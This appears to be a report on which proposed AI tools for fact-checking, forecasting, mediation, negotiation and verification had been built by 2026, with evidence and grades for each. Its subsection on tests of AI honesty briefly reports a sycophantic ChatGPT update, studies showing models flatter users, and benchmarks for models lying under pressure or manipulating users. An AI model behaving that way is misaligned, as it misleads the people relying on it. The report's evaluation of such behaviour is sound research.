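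The agendas discuss enforcement even less often. A confidential auditor can report that a company has broken an agreement, but it can't make the company stop. Forethought's 2025 paper mentions in one sentence that sufficiently reliable AI systems might enforce parts of a treaty. Among the 2026 coordination sketches, the closest to an enforcement tool is the arbitrator that releases money from escrow. Escrow works for a $3,000 website because the customer can deposit the full price in advance. It is hard to think of anything a government or an AI company would deposit that it values as much as winning the race.

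## What was built: context notes, track records and tests of AI honesty

Claim checking has advanced furthest on the social network X, where AI programs now write more than half of the Community Notes that readers see. People still decide which notes appear through their ratings, which a formula scores for agreement between raters who usually disagree.

### How a bot gets to write notes

X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025. X's own engineers, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the process:

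1. **Entry test.** The bot writes 50 trial notes. At least 95% must link to a working web page, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another program compares the notes with ones X has displayed. At least 30% must score above the weakest fifth of those, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.
2. **Posts.** X sends the bot posts that users have flagged as doubtful. A new bot gets only those with the strongest demand, about 430 a day. A bot with a good record can see more than 24,000.
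3. **Quota.** X limits how many notes the bot can submit each day, based on its recent hit rate.
4. **Rating.** Volunteers rate the note, which carries a label saying that AI wrote it. It needs about ten ratings to have a chance of appearing.

A bot's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes, including undecided ones. If 15 of 100 notes are rated helpful and 5 unhelpful, the hit rate is 10%, and the bot may submit 50 notes a day. With 25 helpful and 5 unhelpful, the rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500. Of the 65 accounts that started the entry test, 32 published a note for rating, and 19 of those were still active in mid-2026.

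Reports say that a fellow of the Future of Life Foundation, a nonprofit that helps start AI projects, built the first AI writer to have a Community Note approved on X. They refer to Nathan Young. Young writes in *World's First AI Community Note* that a lead engineer at X credited his team with this, which makes the claim credible. He thanks the foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn for funding but does not call himself a fellow. His bot searched the web, drafted a note with Claude, and opened the cited page to check that it supported the draft. People saw its notes more than 700,000 times in three weeks, although Young called the bot "mediocre" and was still trying to filter out bad notes.

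Young's post mentions no published agenda, but he thanks Deger Turan, the former head of the AI Objectives Institute, for advice, so he was in touch with people who had written one. Forethought's later sketch, from December 2025, cites bot-written notes on X as evidence that its idea was feasible.

### X becomes its own main contributor

AI's share of displayed Community Notes on X grew from about 11% in December 2025 to 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true*. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* attributed this to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

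That turned out to be mostly wrong. After the engineers published their paper, DiResta (2026) reported in *Briefing* that X itself ran the most productive accounts. In September 2026, six accounts running X's Community Writer wrote 55% of all the notes X displayed and more than 90% of the notes AI writers submitted. X had created the program partly so that the company would no longer decide what counted as misinformation.

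Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses only the public interface and has the same quotas as other people's bots. Raters can still reject anything it writes. But outsiders, unlike X's engineers, have to pay to search posts on X or use its Grok model. The company now has a lot of influence over which posts get a proposed note, though it can't make raters accept one.

In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes on about 240,000 occasions, submitted about 40,000 of them, and got about 3,600 displayed. Several programs filter the drafts, including one that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Another program deletes submitted notes that get bad early ratings, so that volunteers don't waste time on them.

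Forethought's browser layer would publish cards based on a similar prediction of helpfulness, whereas X uses the prediction only to decide which notes to submit. About 91% of the notes that passed X's filters in June never received approval. Many got too few ratings, so they weren't necessarily bad, but a browser layer built this way would mostly publish notes that no broad group of readers had endorsed.

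DiResta found that 88% of all notes, human and AI, were waiting for more ratings. But the number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June, among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI, so each kind of writer covered posts that the other had missed.

### Are the AI notes any good?

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the free-market think tank R Street, examined seven months of data to March 2026. It found that 18.0% of AI-written notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. This comparison favors the AI writers because they work from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post, including those that hardly anyone will see.

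Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, removed most of that advantage by running their own bot for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the bot's notes and 18.02% of the human ones. This comparison favours the human notes, which were usually written before the bot's. They had a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for the bot's, and the formula penalises notes with few ratings.

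Li and Bakker therefore also looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored the bot's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Left-leaning raters preferred the bot's notes by nearly as much, but the advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01 in one version of the analysis. When the researchers kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the bot's notes still had a higher average helpfulness score, but the difference in how many notes would have been displayed was not statistically significant.

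On this evidence, AI notes are at least as acceptable to raters as human ones, and probably slightly more. This doesn't show that they are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate, but the study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined.

The Columbia Journalism Review found several AI notes with plain errors, including one that assumed Donald Trump was no longer president. Raters kept these notes from appearing. They also never approved a draft that wrongly dated video of an October 2025 protest to 2017, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, according to the magazine's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz posted the false claim and later deleted it.

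Good notes can also be delayed or never shown. DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built a bot to correct them before the 2026 midterms. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that many government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official had already published. It also describes claims that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral race. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement disputed these claims, and both people and bots proposed notes, but X displayed none of the notes.

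### What a note does to a post

Displayed notes seem to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and an estimate by Chuai and colleagues that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Chuai and colleagues also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. These studies looked at real posts and did not assign notes at random, so they had to estimate how each post would have spread without a note.

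A note's effect on a post's total reach depends on when the note appears. If a false post would get 10,000 reposts and the note appears after 8,000, a 46% drop in the remaining 2,000 prevents 920 reposts, or about 9% of the total. If the note appears after 5,000, it prevents 2,300, or 23%.

AI writers give only limited help with this. A typical post is ten hours old when it enters the small feed open to new bots and about three hours old when it enters the largest feed. R Street found that AI notes then took a median of six hours to get a verdict, about the same as human notes. Adding these medians gives only a rough estimate of the total delay, but it suggests that most AI notes still miss the first six hours, when half of a post's reposts typically happen.

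There is less evidence about whether notes change what people believe. In 2022, Twitter reported from its own surveys that people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with a potentially misleading post. A later experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues found that people had more trust in notes that explained the problem than in generic warning labels. Neither result shows whether people still hold the corrected belief a month later.

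### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

YouTube announced a pilot of context notes in June 2024, Meta in January 2025 and TikTok in April 2025. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three say they based their systems on X's formula, but none has published its code or data as X does. All three announcements came before Forethought's sketch.

Meta's version is the largest of the three and replaced Meta's professional fact-checking program in the United States. By September 2026 it had 1.4 million contributors and had published 50,000 notes. Meta reported that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July, and that it was labelling twice as many posts a day as it had under the fact-checking program.

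The notes don't cover the same claims, though. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta answered that its program was newer and needed time. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, found that about a quarter of Meta's notes in the month before the midterms were about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to review, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

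*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million fact-checking labels that Meta applied in the European Union in 2025. Mündges coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in this argument. The gap is partly due to Meta's software, which copies a fact-checker's label onto every duplicate of a false post, whereas each copy needs its own note. Meta could presumably fix that. A bigger loss is that Meta showed posts with a "false" label to fewer people but doesn't do this with posts that have notes.

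Meta is testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checking there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

TikTok began showing Footnotes to American users in July 2025, when it had nearly 80,000 approved contributors (TikTok, 2025). After reviewing 100 proposed footnotes, Indicator doubted that the feature would catch on (*I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to*). YouTube started by inviting a small group of people to write notes and hired outside evaluators to rate them. Neither company has published much evidence of how many people see the notes.

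### Notes on the rest of the web

People have tried for years to put notes on every web page. In 2009 Google launched Sidewiki, which let people comment beside any page, but closed it two years later. Hypothesis, a nonprofit's tool for annotating web pages, has lasted much longer, mostly by serving teachers and researchers. Neither tool has filtered comments by whether people with different viewpoints agree on them.

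One developer who discussed Forethought's proposal online was building a Chrome extension based on the idea. He thought the software was fairly easy to write and the hard part was finding enough users. He considered starting with a single community, such as the readers of one technology forum, so that someone would see each note. This may be the clearest case of someone building one of the five tools with the sketch in mind, but it was a personal project with no public results.

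### Track records, rhetoric and sources

People kept track records for public figures long before AI could help. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, shows how often it has rated each politician's statements true or false. Its journalists pick claims that look newsworthy or doubtful, so the totals don't measure how often a politician lies. Forethought's tracker would avoid that problem by sampling statements.

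NewsGuard, a company that employs journalists to rate news sites, is closer to a working product. It scores each site out of 100 and displays the rating in a browser extension. Forethought worried about lawsuits, and NewsGuard has faced one. Consortium News sued it for defamation in 2023 over a poor rating. A judge dismissed the case in 2025, but NewsGuard had to defend itself for more than a year. Forethought didn't name the early AI trackers it knew of, and none has become well known since.

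Researchers demonstrated rhetoric highlighting in 2020, five years before Forethought sketched it. Their system, Prta, marked passages in news articles that used any of 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear. Language models have become far better since then, and anyone can now paste an article into a chatbot and ask for the same analysis. That may be why there is little sign of a popular product that does it automatically.

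Citation checking has done better because researchers will pay for it. The company scite classifies the passages that cite a study by whether they support it, contradict it or only mention it, so readers can see how the study has fared. Forethought's slightly different question is whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. Meta's researchers worked on that question with SIDE, which remained a demonstration. It looked for weak citations on Wikipedia and suggested better ones. For the 10% of citations it rated weakest, people preferred its suggestion about 70% of the time.

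Squash, an older project at Duke University, listened to live political speeches and displayed existing fact-checks on the screen when a politician repeated a claim. It sometimes matched a statement with an irrelevant fact-check, and often no relevant one existed. The team set it aside in 2021. Current models could fix most of the bad matches and might write the missing fact-checks, but a mistake on live television would still be very public.

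Software that traces the origin of photos and videos is already in phones and cameras. Content Credentials, a standard developed by Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, attaches a signed record to a file showing how it was made and edited. Google's Pixel 10 phones add one to every photo. The record doesn't show whether a genuine photo has a false caption, and many websites strip it out. Forethought proposed a different kind of tool, which would trace a written claim through a chain of articles to its original evidence. Tools such as scite and Elicit do parts of this, but no public system appears to combine them.

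### Tests of AI honesty

The case for testing models for sycophancy, or flattery, became much stronger in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that praised almost anything users said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then admitted that it had not tracked sycophancy in its tests before launch. Its launch documents for GPT-5 that August included a sycophancy score.

Users may not choose honest models on their own. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the AI that gave them again. This undermines the part of Forethought's plan in which better information leads users to pick better models, unless users consider test results as well as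 their own impressions.

Other tests cover most of the virtues on Forethought's list:

- **Political even-handedness.** Anthropic's November 2025 test is a flip test. It makes matching requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the answers. Google's and xAI's models scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own, which makes the test more credible. OpenAI published a different test of political bias a month earlier.
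- **Lying under pressure.** MASK, by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, finds out what a model believes and then gives it a reason to say something else. More capable models knew more but were not more honest.
- **Bias toward the developer.** DarkBench, which the nonprofit Apart Research helped create, checks whether a chatbot favours its own maker's products, among other manipulative habits.
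- **Calibration.** Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, also asks models how confident they are. When it came out in January 2025, the leading models got fewer than 10% right and were usually confident anyway.
- **Precise statements.** Google DeepMind's SAFE splits a long answer into separate claims and checks each one by searching the web. It resembles the test for "pedantic mode," but it doesn't look for true statements that a reader might misunderstand.

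All of these tests appeared before Forethought's sketch, so the sketch can't have inspired them. *Truthful AI* has a closer link to one of them, TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Owain Evans, the paper's lead author, helped create the test, which AI companies used for years.

Forethought wanted tests that were independent, regularly updated and useful for choosing a model. The closest is AA-Omniscience, released in November 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for developers and buyers. The company later added it to its overall ranking. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is above 50%. The test penalizes bluffing, but it can't distinguish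 a model that is 60% sure from one that is 95% sure, and it doesn't measure flattery or manipulation.

Each of the other tests lacks at least one of the three qualities. Companies run their own tests mainly on models they are about to sell, and academic groups often stop working on theirs after publishing a paper. The Collective Intelligence Project's Weval is independent but only partly covers honesty.

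Governments could make such tests matter more. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and politically neutral. The order set out principles but did not require a score on any public test, so a seller can still call its model neutral based on its own test.

| Tool | What exists | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written notes on X | More than half of the notes X displays | Parallel development |
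| Notes on other platforms | Large program at Meta, smaller ones at TikTok and YouTube | Parallel development |
| Notes on every web page | One developer's Chrome extension, based on Forethought's idea | Prototype |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Research demonstrations such as Prta | Prototype |
| Citation checking | scite in regular use, SIDE as a demonstration | Parallel development |
| AI reliability tracker | Unnamed early versions; PolitiFact and NewsGuard rely on journalists | Prototype |
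| Tests of AI honesty | Many separate tests, few of them both independent and up to date | Parallel development |
| "Pedantic mode" test | SAFE covers part of it | Prototype |
| Tracing photos and videos | Content Credentials in phones and cameras | Parallel development |
| Tracing written claims | Separate parts only | Not built |

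## What was built: forecasting, decision advice, mediation and verification

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones, at least on questions that get a clear answer within a few months. The evidence comes mainly from two long-running comparisons, one by the forecasting platform Metaculus and one by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute.

### Bots against professionals

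Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with ten Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their track records. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the bot team using only the other 198 questions, so that no bot would be selected for getting lucky on the 99 used in the comparison. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

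The score for each question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 50% and the Pros 60%, the bots score about −18. An average of zero means the teams tied. The last column below converts each average into how much more probability, in relative terms, the Pros typically gave to the right answer.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear Pro lead? | Pros' advantage |
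|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The Pros still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

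Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that humans took the top two places in the spring, ahead of an AI from the company Preseen. By 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer contest, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI and human forecasters are equal. He works with Preseen, which gave him a reason to judge the AIs more favorably.

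### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgement about one-off events.

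In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters, the best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. These results don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either.

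ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them into an index on which 100 is perfect. In early July the superforecasters still ranked first overall with 69.3. The fourth-placed system had 67.7, according to Lightning Rod, the company that built it. On market questions alone, Cassi led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6 on 11 August. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had predicted parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027, so progress was slightly ahead of the central estimate.

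The human baseline in this comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024, on questions that don't overlap with those the latest models answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, and that decision-makers ask about messier problems. These criticisms are fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasts. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026. Metaculus's Pros already meet part of the objection because they compete every season and can talk to each other.

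A deeper problem with the market questions is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's own price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93. Of the 527 entries tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while always answering 50% scores about 50.

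Those baseline models are weaker than Cassi's system, which does its own research. But the result matters for questions that no market covers, where an AI forecaster would be most useful. The Financial Times found a similar dependence when it tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI matched the market while relying heavily on market-based trackers.

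### Can people get these forecasts?

Forethought imagined forecasts as easy to get as a Google search, and much of that now exists. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts, whereas a team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts ordinary chatbots only about six months behind these specialised systems. An ordinary user can therefore already get a decent forecast, though chatbots usually don't come with a track record.

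Policy questions tend to be conditional, such as what happens to Y if the government does X. The three companies offer conditional forecasts too, but in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

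Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. For example, a bad economy might lead voters to elect the opposition and then stay bad for another year. A forecaster would be right to predict a weak economy if the opposition wins, even though the opposition did not cause the weakness. The institute is studying this difference between prediction and causation with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

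AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI itself, the subject that most interests the writers of these agendas. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. That summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year.

Some people outside the industry use the forecasts. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents predictions from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts. Public decisions that a government changed because of an AI forecast are much harder to find. De Neufville thinks the main difficulty now is using the forecasts, since an official can't learn from a single probability why something is likely or what would make it less so.

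### Scenarios, open sources and advice

US intelligence agencies had automated open-source analysis well before Forethought sketched it. The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA program that writes sourced summaries of public and commercially available information and answers follow-up questions. The public has more limited tools, such as World Monitor, a free dashboard of news and tracking data. Governments have therefore adopted this technology ahead of citizens, as Forethought feared.

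Scenario tools are less mature. In Snow Globe, an open-source program from IQT Labs, language models play the sides in a wargame and another model judges what happens. Forethought's later design is similar. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has been building a similar system for the US military, and the New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had a chatbot that let analysts question simulated foreign leaders. None of this shows that simulated scenarios improve decisions, and the agencies with the best evidence have little reason to publish it.

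Some leaders consult ordinary chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion, and was criticised for it. Records obtained by New Scientist show that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

Whether such advice helps seems to depend on who gets it. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to business performance. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The researchers suspected that the struggling owners asked about harder problems. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a better one could still give people advice they can't carry out.

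In an experiment with 991 people, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) found that access to an AI assistant improved the accuracy of participants' forecasts by 24% to 28%. An assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as a well-designed one, so it isn't clear what caused the improvement.

Several of Forethought's personal tools exist in narrow or partial form:

- ChatGPT Pulse, from September 2025, prepares a daily briefing from a user's chats and, with permission, calendar and email. It is much shallower than a chief of staff's analysis of one decision.
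- The main chatbots have study modes that question a student before giving the answer. OpenAI launched its version in July 2025.
- Instagram lets people see and edit the topics its software thinks they like, though it still chooses the posts.
- Twitter, as X was then called, ran something like a guardian angel for angry replies. Software detected offensive language in a draft and asked the writer to reconsider. In a randomised test by Katsaros and colleagues (2022), people who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who couldn't.

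The Twitter result is the best evidence that a well-timed warning changes behaviour. The effect was small, on one kind of mistake, and Twitter could reach all its users without asking them to install anything.

### The Habermas Machine

The founding experiment in AI mediation is the work of Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in *Science* in October 2024. They named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought fair discussion could lead people to agreement. It works with small groups, usually of about five:

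1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to find the most promising drafts.
5. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
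6. The system drafts and ranks revised statements using the criticisms, and the members choose between the old winner and the new one.

The voting rule is meant to select a draft that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. For example, suppose five people rank three drafts about voting at 16. Draft A supports it, B supports it for local elections only, and C opposes it. Two people rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B wins even though only one person ranks it first, because it beats both A and C by three votes to two.

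The study involved 5,734 people, 439 of whom took part in the comparison with human mediators. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements clearer, more informative and less biased. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers had picked at random and paid extra for good statements. A professional might have done better.

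Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. A measure of agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, roughly as much as if four people in 100 changed sides on an evenly split question. The best statements kept to the majority's position while giving dissenters some weight. The team got similar results from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population, which is a useful replication but not an independent one.

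Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told The Guardian that a minority might be too small to influence the statement yet suffer most from the result. She also pointed out that participants don't get to explain their feelings to one another, which is how people often come to sympathise with the other side. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine can't check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

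People may not want an AI in this role. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) described either human-run or AI-run deliberation to 1,850 Germans. Those who read about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. Tessler's participants liked the technology after trying it, but nobody in this survey had tried it.

DeepMind has released code for a version of the Habermas Machine that runs on ordinary language models. The most demanding real-world test of a related method took place during the war in Gaza. From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues combined language models with repeated online dialogues among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The resulting statements, including demands to world leaders, had at least 84% support on each side. That level of agreement is impressive in wartime, but peacebuilders are unusually willing to look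 for common ground, and neither government had to act on the result.

A local government has used simpler tools on a larger scale. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to vote on each other's ideas for the area's next 25 years, and software from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results, much as Talk to the City would. County leaders had asked for the exercise and planned to use the results, which therefore had a clearer way to influence decisions than those of the laboratory groups. The exercise identified existing agreement but included no negotiation over the remaining disagreements.

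### Negotiations and rulings that bind people

AI has negotiated binding contracts for years. In a 2021 pilot, Walmart's Canadian branch used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers. It reached deals with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and saved 1.5% on average. Walmart then extended the system to other countries. The chatbot negotiates for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. The supplier is a person typing replies, without a representative or a neutral mediator.

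Anthropic came closer to Forethought's design with Project Deal, which it described in April 2026. Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. Employees represented by a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one mostly didn't notice that theirs were worse. The sales were real, but the participants were colleagues trading for small sums, so they had good reason not to mind a bad price.

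In larger experiments, as in the laboratory studies of dishonest delegates, nobody has to live with the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by competitors in an international contest. Warm agents reached more deals and did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share.

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers a large share of private arbitration in the United States, launched a commercial AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its past construction cases. The software summarises each side's claims, analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it.

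Both sides must agree to use the service, and the award is as binding as any other. The AAA started with cases where most of the evidence is in writing, the kind Forethought had in mind. The safeguard of human review depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads each draft. An arbitrator who approves nearly every draft adds little, so it would be worth publishing how often arbitrators change the result.

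The startup Fortuna offers Arbitrus as an arbitrator that decides cases without a human. Parties can agree in a contract to use it, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner may have to ask a court to enforce the award, and courts have had little chance to rule on awards that no human made.

### Verification is still mostly a demonstration

A pilot that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic shows that confidential verification is still at an early stage. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, set up a secure chip so that the government could test a model without seeing it and without showing its owner the questions. Instead of secret material, the participants used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and a public set of biology questions. The pilot therefore tested the technical setup without requiring either side to trust it with a secret.

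OpenMined has also let outside researchers study recommendation software at LinkedIn and Dailymotion using real private data, without direct access to that data. The project was for the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that New Zealand and France started. It resembles structured transparency, but the companies had volunteered, and people rather than an AI auditor asked the questions.

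The underlying hardware has spread much faster. Since 2024, Apple has used secure servers to run AI requests that it can't read, and WhatsApp and Google later introduced similar systems. These systems let a company prove to its users that it isn't looking at their data, whereas an AI treaty would need proof to a rival that the company isn't hiding anything. Nvidia's software for confirming which country a chip is in, which Reuters reported in December 2025, is closer to what a treaty would need, but customers can choose whether to install it. No two AI companies or governments are publicly known to rely on an AI auditor to check an agreement between them.

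### Does commercial demand explain the pattern?

Commercial demand explains much of what has been built. Companies pay for cheaper purchasing, quicker arbitration and private computing, and all three have moved beyond trials. Traders pay for forecasts, and one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Boardy, an AI that talks to people by phone and introduces them to investors and customers, is a commercial form of Forethought's background networking. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix gross errors on their own but neglect subtle biases that don't hurt sales. The gap between what chatbots can do and how well they advise a struggling business owner fits that view.

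Demand doesn't explain everything that was built. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in Metaculus's spring tournament, competing for a share of $50,000. DeepMind built the Habermas Machine with no obvious product in mind. Intelligence agencies paid for Osiris because they wanted it themselves.

Demand has also shaped what these tools do. Pactum represents the side that pays for it. A neutral mediator or auditor has to serve both sides, but each side would prefer a tool that gives it an advantage, or at least one that the other side pays for. Arbitration avoided this problem because courts, contracts and a trusted institution already existed, so the American Arbitration Association only had to add software.

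None of the tools below was clearly built in response to a published agenda. The peacebuilding project comes closest, since Konya had earlier co-written *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, but an author continuing his own work is weak evidence that the agenda persuaded anyone else.

| Tool | Furthest example | Evidence of real use | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts on request | FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen | Traders and researchers use them | Parallel development |
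| Scenario planning | Snow Globe and military wargames | Little public evidence | Prototype |
| Automated open-source analysis | Osiris | Thousands of intelligence analysts | Parallel development |
| Briefings and tutoring | ChatGPT Pulse, study modes | Ordinary users | Parallel development |
| Feed that users won't regret | Instagram's topic controls | Covers a small part of the design | Prototype |
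| Guardian angel | Twitter's prompt on angry replies | Small effect in a randomised test | Prototype |
| Group facilitation | Habermas Machine, Bowling Green's consultation | Advisory results only | Parallel development |
| Background networking | Boardy | Business introductions | Parallel development |
| Negotiation for one side | Pactum | Binding supplier contracts | Parallel development |
| Delegates on both sides | Project Deal | Small sales among colleagues | Prototype |
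| Arbitration | AAA's AI arbitrator | Binding awards, with a human signature | Parallel development |
| Confidential verification | British pilot with Anthropic | Stand-in model and data | Prototype |
| Continuous oversight of public institutions | Separate parts only | None | Not built |
| Charter tech | General chatbots can review a draft constitution | No dedicated public tool | Not built |

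## What funders paid for compared with what the lists asked for

Coefficient Giving made the largest public offer of grants for the kinds of tools on these lists. It opened a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning around the time it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, in late 2025. It planned to give out $8 million to $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. At an average of $500,000, that would have paid for 16 to 20 projects.

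Applications were due by 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, whose staff were judging the proposals. It said it would still review them but expected to support fewer than planned.

### What the call asked for

In the forecasting half of the call, Coefficient Giving wanted software that turns a written explanation into a model with numbers and causal links, and software that writes and settles large sets of questions, which Finnveden had recommended in 2024, as well as programs that produce a probability. It also wanted tools to draft scenarios, explain a forecast to the people who have to use it, or break a vague question into specific ones. If an official asked what a new rule on DNA orders would do, for example, the last kind of tool might suggest forecasting how many companies would comply and how much the price of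 an order would rise.

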